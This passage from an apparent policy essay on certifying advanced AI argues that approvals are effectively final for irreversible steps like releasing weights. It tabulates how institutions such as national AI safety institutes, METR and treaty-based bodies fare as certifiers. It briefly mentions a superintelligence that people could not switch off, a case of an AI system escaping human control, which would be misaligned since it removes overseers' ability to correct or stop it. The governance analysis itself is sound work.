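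This objection is weaker than it looks for decisions that people can reverse. A finding valid for one year can permit a year of training up to a stated limit, or a year of use in hospitals, and a company can plan around that. Airlines buy aircraft that last for decades even though regulators can suspend their operating certificates.

It is much stronger for decisions that nobody can undo. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so a certifier that withdraws its approval a year later changes nothing. The same would be true of building a superintelligence that people could not switch off. Any approval is then in effect final, even if the certificate has an expiry date. A certifier would have to apply a far stricter standard than it would apply to an annual renewal, because it could not count on a later review to correct its mistakes.

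The table applies the six tests to each candidate in late 2026, and to the three designs as their supporters would presumably build them.

| Candidate | Access | Technical method | Independence | Legal mandate | Acceptance by rivals | Power to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Strong for single models | Fairly good | No power over developers | Doubtful in China | Only if developers allow new tests |
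| CAISI (United States) | Voluntary | Good for single models | Tied to support for American industry | Weak | Very doubtful in China | Only if developers allow new tests |
| EU AI Office | Legal right, for models on the EU market | Can hire experts | Good | Strong, but none to issue an all-clear | Partial | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Published research | Review only | Fairly good | None to certify | Fairly broad | Yes, in each edition |
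| UN scientific panel | Published research | Review only | Disputed | Advisory | The United States opposed it | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Good, with growing reliance on AI | Good, but Anthropic chose it | Agreement with the company | Untested | While access lasts |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Narrow | Good on selected questions | Varies | Agreements with the company | Untested | Only if OpenAI agrees to more work |
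| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company decides | Not specified | Companies choose them | None | Unlikely | Not specified |
| Super Intelligence Force | None stated | None stated | Poor | Coordination | No | Yes, if the president wishes |
| Auditors under state law | Companies within the state's reach | Checks on compliance | Depends on who pays | Varies by statute | Unlikely | At the next audit |
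| American–Chinese dialogue | None | None yet | Poor: both sides want to lead | Political agreement | Yes, between the two | Yes |
| Agency on the nuclear model | By treaty | Good for chips, poor for alignment | Good | Strong | Yes, if both join | Yes, every year |
| Commission on the smallpox model | By invitation | Needs an agreed criterion | Very good | Weak | Good | Yes, if permanent |
| Joint finding by rival states | Mutual | Limited by secrecy | Each checks the other | By agreement | Good between the two | Either side can withdraw |
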